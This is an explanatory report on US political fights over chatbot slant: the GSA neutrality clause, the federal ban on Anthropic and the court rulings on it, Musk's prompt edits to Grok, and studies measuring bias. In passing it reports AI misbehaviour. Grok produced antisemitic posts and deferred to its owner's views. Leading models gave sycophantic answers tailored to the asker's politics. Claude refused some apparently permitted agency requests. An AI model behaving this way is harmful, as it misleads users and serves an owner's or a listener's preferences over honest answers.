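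People who agree with Trump that chatbots lean left seem to have been heard even less. None of the prominent commenters appears to have argued for a stronger or clearer neutrality rule. The administration had already put their case in the first draft, so they may have seen no need to defend it. But Longino's norms require criticism from all relevant perspectives, and a conservative user with a collection of slanted answers could have helped GSA write the testable criteria that the trade association wanted. GSA instead dropped the rule after hearing mainly from people who disliked it.

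### Tests without a stated standard

A good argument for keeping test questions secret is that vendors who know them in advance can train a model to answer them well without making it any fairer. ACT accepted this and proposed a compromise in which the government would keep the questions secret but give vendors a general description of its tests when they signed the contract, and would not change that description afterwards.

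Under GSA's final clause, the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content", but the clause no longer prohibits such content or lists principles to explain it. Vendors must still supply, on request, their methods of testing against "unbiased AI principles", although GSA removed those principles from the clause. The principles are in the executive order, which still names DEI as a dogma.

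Suppose an official asks a chatbot to summarise a report on crop yields and the chatbot adds a sentence about climate change. Testers might disagree about whether that sentence is useful context or unsolicited ideology. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, told Will that she supports testing models for bias but does not know what the phrase about ideological content means. She worried that officials could label some content ideological and refuse to work with the company that produced it. Anex-Ries thought the remaining wording could still let an official "force the hand of a vendor", though less easily than the earlier drafts.

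Shared standards have to bind the people who apply them, so a hidden test that binds nobody outside the agency cannot serve as one. Under the June draft, an agency that wanted to charge a vendor for removing its model at least had to explain what the model had done wrong. An agency can suspend a model "at any time" without a finding of fault, so it could stop using a chatbot after a bad score without defending the test. The vendor might then change the public version of its model too, based on a guess about what the agency objected to.

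GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a temporary departure from its normal regulations that stays in force until the agency withdraws it or makes it a permanent rule. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that formal rulemaking will follow. GSA has promised another comment period but has not set a date. Agencies normally answer the main comments when they publish a permanent rule, so GSA may still have to explain what it means by ideological content.

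## The US government's ban on Anthropic and the retaliation lawsuits

A week before GSA published its first draft, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Although the dispute was over military use rather than slanted answers, it belongs with the fights over "woke AI" because Trump called the company "woke" when he announced the ban. Two federal courts then reached opposite conclusions on whether the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

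### Sacks's accusations in 2025

David Sacks, who helped design the executive order on "woke AI", had attacked Anthropic in October 2025, after one of its founders published an essay about his fears about AI. Sacks wrote on X that the company was spreading fear to get regulation that would benefit itself and hurt start-ups. He also accused it of trying to introduce "woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states.

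Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement a week later. He listed policies that the company and the administration agreed on. He also denied that Anthropic's models were unusually biased, citing a study from the conservative Manhattan Institute. In November the company published its own test of how even-handedly its models treat the two parties.

Sacks held a White House post but attached no penalty to his complaint, and Amodei answered it with reasons and checkable evidence. The accusation about motives was harder to settle, because a company can sincerely favour a regulation that also benefits it.

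### From a contract dispute to a ban

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out the two uses. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on those two uses. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, gives this account of the negotiations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

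Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. The Department thought that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department, exchanged emails and draft wording. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei wrote a long essay and gave an interview, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a January memo requiring "any lawful use" language in the Department's AI contracts. Up to this point the dispute met Longino's norms fairly well, because each side had stated its standard and was replying to the other's reasons.

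On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive government systems and so are kept out of them. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

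Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump posted that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would not dictate how the military fights. He told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Department and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation. He also said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology".

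The "woke" label was no help in judging whether Claude could safely choose targets. It also fit poorly with the people who later backed Anthropic's legal position. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists retired military officers, Catholic theologians, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation among those who filed supporting briefs.

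Agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude within days. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk. Michael had given the Department's reasons in a four-page memo written on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The Department's rules assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it was written by Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic.

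### How courts test for retaliation

The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for their opinions, but officials often act for several reasons. Suppose a town cancels a cleaning contract a week after the firm's owner attacks the mayor in the local paper. If the firm did poor work, the timing may be a coincidence. A company that alleges retaliation therefore has to prove three things in turn.

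Anthropic must first show that it engaged in protected speech. The government told Lin that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. She replied that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, and cited *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on the NRA's business partners as unrelated to speech. The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard Anthropic's other case, agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy about AI safety.

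The company must then show that the government took adverse action against it. Lin asked whether the measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and the government did not dispute that they would. The appeals court also readily found that the company had met this requirement.

Finally, the company has to link its speech to the government's action. Under the rule Lin applied, it must show that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway, but proving that it could have is not enough. The appeals court stated the test more briefly, requiring Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the action.

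### Two readings of the same week

Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial, finding that the undisputed facts settled them.

Lin drew her evidence of motive mainly from the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and both he and Trump had accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite and Amodei had offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Michael's memo was more explicit. It said that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when the company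 began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin pointed out that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. She found no sign that anyone had called the company a supply-chain risk before the disagreement became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April the government began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model, for cybersecurity. Lin thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have sent that email or started those discussions.

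Another of Lin's arguments is weaker. The government said in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin concluded that accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic the penalty, so the refusal alone could not explain it. But officials may have come to distrust Anthropic because it refused.

The three-judge panel in Washington ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the Department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas also started from the timeline in the passage on speech that Reason reprinted. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had rewarded it with a contract. Amodei's January essay called for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Department kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic refused the clause. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's "pungent" language and noted that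 the post described Anthropic's conduct as a lesson in how not "to do business" with the Pentagon.

Anthropic's advocacy was already old by early 2026, as Judge Katsas observed, and so were its restrictions, as Judge Lin observed. The Department's insistence on removing the restrictions was new, as was the public fight about it. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the clause and criticised the demand, so it is impossible to tell from its date whether the refusal or the criticism provoked Hegseth.

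Michael's memo is better evidence of retaliation than the timing, because in it he gives hostility in the press as a separate reason for the exclusion. Katsas wrote that the court could "discern no causal connection" between speech and exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with the memo. It would have been easier to defend a more cautious finding that the Department would have excluded Claude for the refusal alone.

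Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without deciding the speech question, because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the panel's hearing in May, she said that "for the life of me" she saw no evidence of malice, according to Law & Crime. Of the four judges who have ruled, one found retaliation, two found none and one did not need to decide. The rulings partly follow party lines. Trump appointed the two judges in the majority and President Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson was appointed by George H. W. Bush, a Republican.

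### Why both rulings can stand

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, which Congress worded differently and assigned to different courts. The D.C. Circuit panel's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerns only one of the designations.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion from the Department's supply chain under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
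| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Nature of the risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |
| Fair chance to respond | No, because notice came too late | Yes, because the Department gave notice promptly afterwards |

Lin could not overturn that exclusion because Section 4713 sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit and bars other courts from reviewing them. The D.C. Circuit panel did not have to judge Trump's order to the civilian agencies, and neither court binds the other. Under the two rulings, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude and a defence contractor may still buy it for unrelated business.

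The wording also helps explain why the judges disagreed about the statutes. Lin read § 3252 as a law against hidden attacks, and a company that openly insists on its contract terms is hardly doing that. The other statute uses broader terms, "any person" and "manipulate" instead of "adversary" and "subvert", although Henderson did not think that even this law covered Anthropic. The difference in wording does not reconcile the judges' findings on speech. Both findings can be correct only if Hegseth had different motives for different measures. This is possible, since a narrow exclusion is easier to explain without anger than a government-wide ban.

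The government appealed Lin's provisional order to the Ninth Circuit appeals court on 2 April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. When Lin issued her final ruling, she refused to suspend it even for seven days. The Daily Journal could not reach the Justice Department to ask about a further appeal (*Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*, 2026).

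Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's words pointed to a narrower set of threats.

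Congress could also settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would ban designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

### A buyer's right to refuse terms

The government's best argument is that nobody has to buy a product on terms they dislike. A military that needs a supplier's permission may be refused it when it matters. Hegseth also objected that technology executives are unelected. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress should change it, and until it does, a company that restricts lawful surveillance by contract is making policy without an electoral mandate.

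Besides setting contract terms, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles. The D.C. Circuit panel noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. A buyer can't determine a model's values just by reading its code, so the buyer has some reason to care what the maker wants. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

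Lin examined similar incidents and found them much less significant. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive talking with another contractor had questioned a use of Claude. Nobody at the company had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Department that he had no objection.

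She also found that Michael's memo rested on a mistake. He feared that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and that the Department tests every new version first. The government then dropped the argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a letter, but the Department imposed the penalty before showing it the memo.

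The best argument against the government is that it could have stopped buying from Anthropic. Lin had already made this point in March, when she wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). Her orders never required the Department to keep Anthropic as a supplier. Courts also give the government more freedom over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin held that Hegseth had exceeded a customer's powers by forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic, and that the government would have lost even under the more lenient rules for employers and customers. The government conceded that no statute authorised that part of his order.

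The government answered that ending its own contracts would leave Claude in products that other contractors supply. That concern is fair and supports an exclusion that reaches subcontractors on military systems, which is roughly what the panel upheld. But it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that makes army boots shouldn't use it to answer customers' emails.

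Alan Rozenshtein, who had defended the order on "woke AI" as a legitimate choice by a buyer, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The two positions are consistent because a buyer can specify what it wants and go elsewhere if the seller won't provide it, whereas Hegseth's ultimatum threatened Anthropic with harm far beyond the lost sale if it refused. Under tempered equality, this matters regardless of whether his target was Anthropic's speech or its refusal, because in either case he used state power to end an argument he had called understandable three days before.

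The panel's reasoning could also apply to disputes about political slant. The panel treated restrictions that a developer trains into a model as part of a national-security risk, so a chatbot's value specification may count against its developer even if the developer is open about it. A department might make the same argument against a model it considers too progressive or too conservative, though it would still have to connect the slant to national security. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the ruling's breadth in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of greater uncertainty for contractors.

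### The cost of speaking

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100 percent and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the risk of association with the company. One partner had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

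The government replied that Anthropic had continued to speak freely and grow. Lin gave this little weight because her provisional order had lifted most of the pressure. But the narrower exclusion stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it. The judges described the harm in that order as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic's growth suggests that a large AI company can survive losing the Pentagon's business. It is weak evidence of what the whole ban would have done, or of how a smaller firm that sells mainly to the military would fare.

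The description also leaves out the effect on other companies. Four trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated the same way, without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. These statements are evidence of fear, but the people who made them were evidently still willing to speak.

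The industry as a whole did not stay silent. The D.C. Circuit listed more than a dozen briefs for Anthropic and one for the government. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the same trade group publicly expressed concern on the day the panel ruled. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had also criticised GSA's draft contract clause under their own names that summer.

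None of the largest AI developers is listed in its own name among the signers of the D.C. Circuit briefs. Trade associations represented technology companies, and employees of OpenAI and Google signed "in their personal capacities". Companies often let an association argue for them, so their absence doesn't prove that they were afraid, but filing through an association does spread the risk of annoying the government. Objecting to a clause on commercial grounds is also safer than disputing the president's position on autonomous weapons.

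Comparison with the period before the ban is also difficult because the Department's other suppliers may already have been silent. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that they had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. If he was right, their silence after the ban would show no change. But a company about to raise such a concern in March 2026 would have had good reason to drop it. During the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

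## Grok and changes ordered by its owner

Elon Musk did not need a contract, subpoena or ban to change how Grok answers political questions, because he controls xAI, the company that makes it. He founded xAI in 2023 and made it part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Grok is available as a separate chatbot and as an account on X, Musk's social network, where people ask it to settle arguments. xAI describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking".

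### Complaints that Grok was too liberal

Soon after Grok launched in late 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave it the Political Compass, a quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. Its answers scored as left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT's. Musk promised immediate changes to move Grok closer to neutral.

Musk had a plausible explanation for Grok's left-wing lean. In a July 2025 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he wrote that the internet has far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense because "The right doesn't write very much!" Brookings also blames training text from Reddit and Wikipedia, though it opposes making chatbots more conservative as a remedy. If they are right, the lean was unintended and xAI had good reason to correct it.

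Musk often objected to individual answers. In June 2025 a user on X complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America "more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Under the instructions xAI had written by 6 July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. A good correction would have explained whether to count attacks or deaths, but Musk had objected to Grok's sources.

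The next month someone asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it said misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and wrote, "Will fix in the morning." The next day a new version named low birth rates, a frequent concern of his. Evidence can't settle which threat is biggest, so Musk had replaced one debatable opinion with another.

### The published prompts

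Before Musk's corrections that summer, two scandals had drawn attention to Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, users found an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee". In May, Grok began bringing up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without permission. It removed the change within hours and began publishing its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

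Unlike Gemini's critics, Grok's could now read many of its instructions and follow the changes, of which there were at least five in July 2025:

| Date | Change to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 6 July | Grok should assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and should "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims |
| After 8 July | xAI removes the line about politically incorrect claims |
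| 11 July | Grok should be more independent and "not blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media |
| By 15 July | Grok should answer from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |
| 15 July | xAI again allows politically incorrect answers |

PolitiFact connects the first change to Musk's announcement on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

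### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and so was easy to manipulate.

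xAI gave a fuller account on 12 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes. It apologised and said that an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. One of those instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

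Many people had blamed the posts on the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI had published two days earlier. If xAI was right, the main cause was text that outsiders had never seen. The software developer Simon Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find the sentence xAI quoted. He urged the company to update its public collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. xAI restored the published line a week later, and no comparable posts are known to have followed, which gives some support to its account. The company did not say who at xAI had written the old instructions or what they were for.

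Users also noticed that Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a political question. xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and so looked up what xAI or Musk had said. In response, the company added the line about independent analysis. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* (2025), it acknowledged in the prompt that copying its developers' views was the wrong policy for a truth-seeking AI, and promised to fix the model itself.

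### How far the answers moved

In September 2025, The New York Times tested how the prompts affected Grok's answers. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, through xAI's developer interface, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. By the 11 July version, more than half the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

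xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the shift. But the result also suggests that a prompt is a crude tool, because an instruction to distrust the media can change answers on subjects that its writer never had in mind.

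Brookings tested seven chatbots that autumn, using the 62 questions of the Political Compass and 16 from a quiz by the Pew Research Center. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh conversations, took the most frequent answer, and compared the results with Rozado's from 2024. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. The others still leaned left when they answered. On Pew's quiz, however, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal", so both the size of its shift and the side it ended up on depended on the quiz.

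Brookings thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause. The Times's results and the speed of the changes point more towards the prompt, though xAI may have used both. A few complaints from Musk had visibly shifted Grok's answers, while Brookings found no sign that pressure from Washington had shifted those of the other chatbots. Brookings ran its test before OMB issued its memo, so it could not measure any effect of the new contract terms.

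### Grok in 2026

Grok's answers have continued to raise questions about Musk's influence. In November 2025 Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson at boxing. Musk said users had manipulated it with hostile prompts. When The Washington Post tested six chatbots in June 2026, Grok argued only the left-wing side more often than only the right-wing side, but it took Musk's position on trans rights, as The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports.

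In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and GPT the Democrat in 97 percent. Grok chose Republicans less often in heavily Democratic districts, but still did so in 47 of 72. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) adds that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and posts from X in 41 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and the Grok results may likewise differ from what Grok's users see.

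When the researchers cut off Grok's web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Its preference for Republicans therefore seems to depend heavily on what it finds in web searches. The study doesn't show that Musk ordered this preference, and GPT leaned at least as far the other way without any known order from an owner. But the researchers also saw additional instructions, hidden from users, in some Grok requests. xAI still keeps a public collection of prompts for the chatbot and the X account, but it may not contain everything Grok receives.

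### How federal agencies treated Grok

The antisemitic posts did not visibly deter the Pentagon from working with xAI. On 14 July 2025, six days after the posts, xAI announced a defence contract worth up to $200 million, like those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Katie Miller, an xAI employee married to Trump's deputy chief of staff, called Grok the "only truth-seeking AI available to the US Government". The Pentagon had presumably chosen its suppliers before the posts appeared, but it said it was "excited to work" with the companies.

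GSA was less consistent. Employees told Wired that GSA's leaders were still asking about progress on Grok the week after the posts, according to Futurism. Then, just before a deal was due to be announced, GSA told staff to take Grok out. Two employees blamed the posts, but Musk had also fallen out with Trump that summer, so the posts may not have been the only reason. GSA gave no public explanation beyond telling reporters that a model's absence was not "a final determination", according to FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. On 25 September it announced the 42-cent agreement. The announcement included Musk's thanks to Trump but did not mention the July posts or the Unbiased AI Principles (GSA, 2025).

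People outside the government did invoke the principles, beginning with the August letter from Public Citizen (2025) and its allies. As Axios' *Civil rights groups urge gov to drop Grok* (2025) observed, most of these groups oppose many of Trump's policies, yet they relied on his order. When FedScoop asked about their second letter, xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies," and GSA and OMB did not comment.

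No agency is known to have used the principles against Grok, although some officials had doubts about the model. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* summarises a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that GSA officials had warned that Grok was overly compliant and open to manipulation. Musk had described much the same fault in July 2025. The Pentagon nevertheless approved Grok for classified systems in February 2026. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, according to the Journal report in the AI Incident Database, while Anthropic was refusing those terms. That difference is enough to explain why the Pentagon welcomed xAI and punished Anthropic. It also suggests that the Pentagon cared less about neutrality than about control over how it could use the model.

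Agencies made little use of Grok despite its approval. The American Bazaar reported that Reuters found it in only three of more than 400 documented federal uses of AI in 2025.

### Whose complaints led to changes

xAI published Grok's prompts, which made its instructions easier for critics to challenge than Google's. The Times could test Grok under its old instructions, and anyone could quote a line and argue that it was unfair. Critics could also cite xAI's promise of truth and neutrality as a standard, although the company decided what that promise meant.

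Whether xAI acted on a complaint depended largely on whether Musk agreed with it. Conservative users who thought Grok too liberal got results when Musk took their side, sometimes by the next day. In early July, other users complained that Grok had tilted to the right. It had told one person that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to Fortune (2025). Musk made these users no comparable promise, and the prompt of 11 July moved Grok further right. xAI did act on complaints about antisemitism and about searches for Musk's views, but those faults embarrassed the company, and fixing them did not require Musk to give up a political opinion. xAI added an instruction for Grok to ignore Musk's beliefs when answering, but he could still order the company to rewrite it.

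Musk's defenders can reply that a newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line, and that people who dislike Grok can use ChatGPT. They can also point out that he is unusually open about what he does. Outsiders can often match a change in Grok to one of his posts, but they still don't know who at Google approved the instruction behind Gemini's pictures. Other owners and executives may have as much influence over their chatbots and exert that influence privately.

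These are good reasons for the law to leave the choice to Musk, and a government can do more damage because it can punish many companies at once. But Longino's norm of tempered equality covers economic as well as political power. Even if officials had never written a letter or an order about chatbots, a user with better evidence than Musk would have had less influence over Grok than he did.

State pressure could in theory restrain an owner like Musk. Federal agencies had a written rule requiring neutrality, contracts with xAI, a formal complaint from more than 30 organisations, and officials who doubted the product. But they extended Grok's use, and no results of any government check against the neutrality rule have been made public.

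## Tests of political slant by researchers, companies and a newspaper

Without published government checks, the public evidence about political slant comes from universities, campaign groups, a newspaper and the AI companies. In most of their tests, the leading chatbots lean left by American standards. The size of the lean varies between tests, and a chatbot can look even-handed in one and partisan in another, partly because the testers define slant differently.

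### Four ways to measure slant

Many researchers give chatbots a political quiz such as the Political Compass. Quizzes are inexpensive to run, and researchers can put the same questions to people. But a model that must agree or disagree with each statement cannot give a balanced answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) instead gave a model 84 sentence openings to complete, and the model set out several perspectives every time. The paper argues that the left lean in earlier studies may come from the quiz format. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) adds that quizzes hide refusals. A chatbot that would tell a real user it has no opinions still has to pick an option, and the researcher records the pick as a preference.

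The forced-choice format is unlikely to fully explain the results. If models had no leaning, they should pick right-leaning answers about as often as left-leaning ones, but they don't. A quiz may reveal a real tendency that seldom appears in ordinary use.

The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put survey questions to six leading models and changed only how the asker introduced himself. Without an introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When he claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent, a much smaller change.

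Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models treat an anonymous questioner as an academic who wants progressive answers. When asked which option the questioner hoped to hear, the models named the Democratic one 75 percent of the time, even without an introduction. The researchers concede that a model's account of what it expects is weak evidence. The change in the models' answers after an introduction is much stronger evidence, since it was large and appeared in all six models. A conservative who mentions his politics may therefore get far more conservative answers from a chatbot than a quiz would predict.

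Even the same quiz can give different results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight downloadable models in 14 languages and concluded that a single run through the Political Compass is unreliable. Some models' positions seemed to vary by language.

Other methods use longer answers. A tester can record whether each answer includes left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Researchers can also show the answers to members of the public and ask which way each answer leans. A fourth method, paired prompts, checks how a chatbot treats users from opposite sides. The tester asks for one essay in favour of a policy and another against it, then compares their quality.

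Each method has its own weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single score. David Rozado combined four measures in a January 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute. He gave chatbots quizzes, compared their wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, examined their policy recommendations, and measured how favourably they wrote about politicians on each side. Most chatbots leaned left on all four measures, though to different degrees.

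### One answer about the death penalty

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. The chatbot replies that supporters consider execution a just punishment and a deterrent, while opponents point to wrongful convictions. It then concludes that the risk of killing an innocent person makes abolition the better policy.

A tester who codes arguments would record this answer as balanced because it includes both sides. A quiz would make the same chatbot choose between keeping and abolishing the penalty, and it would presumably choose abolition and score as left-leaning. Both results are valid, because the coding measures whether users hear the other side's case and the quiz measures which side the chatbot prefers.

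Paired prompts could produce a third result, because a chatbot that wrote equally good essays for and against the death penalty would get a perfect score whichever side it preferred. A conservative could fairly say that a chatbot which helps everyone but always reaches left-wing conclusions is still slanted. Its maker could just as fairly reply that users got the arguments and help they wanted. Measurement can't settle this dispute, because it depends on what a chatbot owes its users.

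### How 10,000 Americans rated the answers

In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of how ordinary readers perceive slant. They collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models built by eight companies. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They said whether one answer was more biased, both were or neither was, and in which direction any bias leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, or about 18 each.

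Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models came second, despite Musk's promises of neutrality. On average, participants' ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

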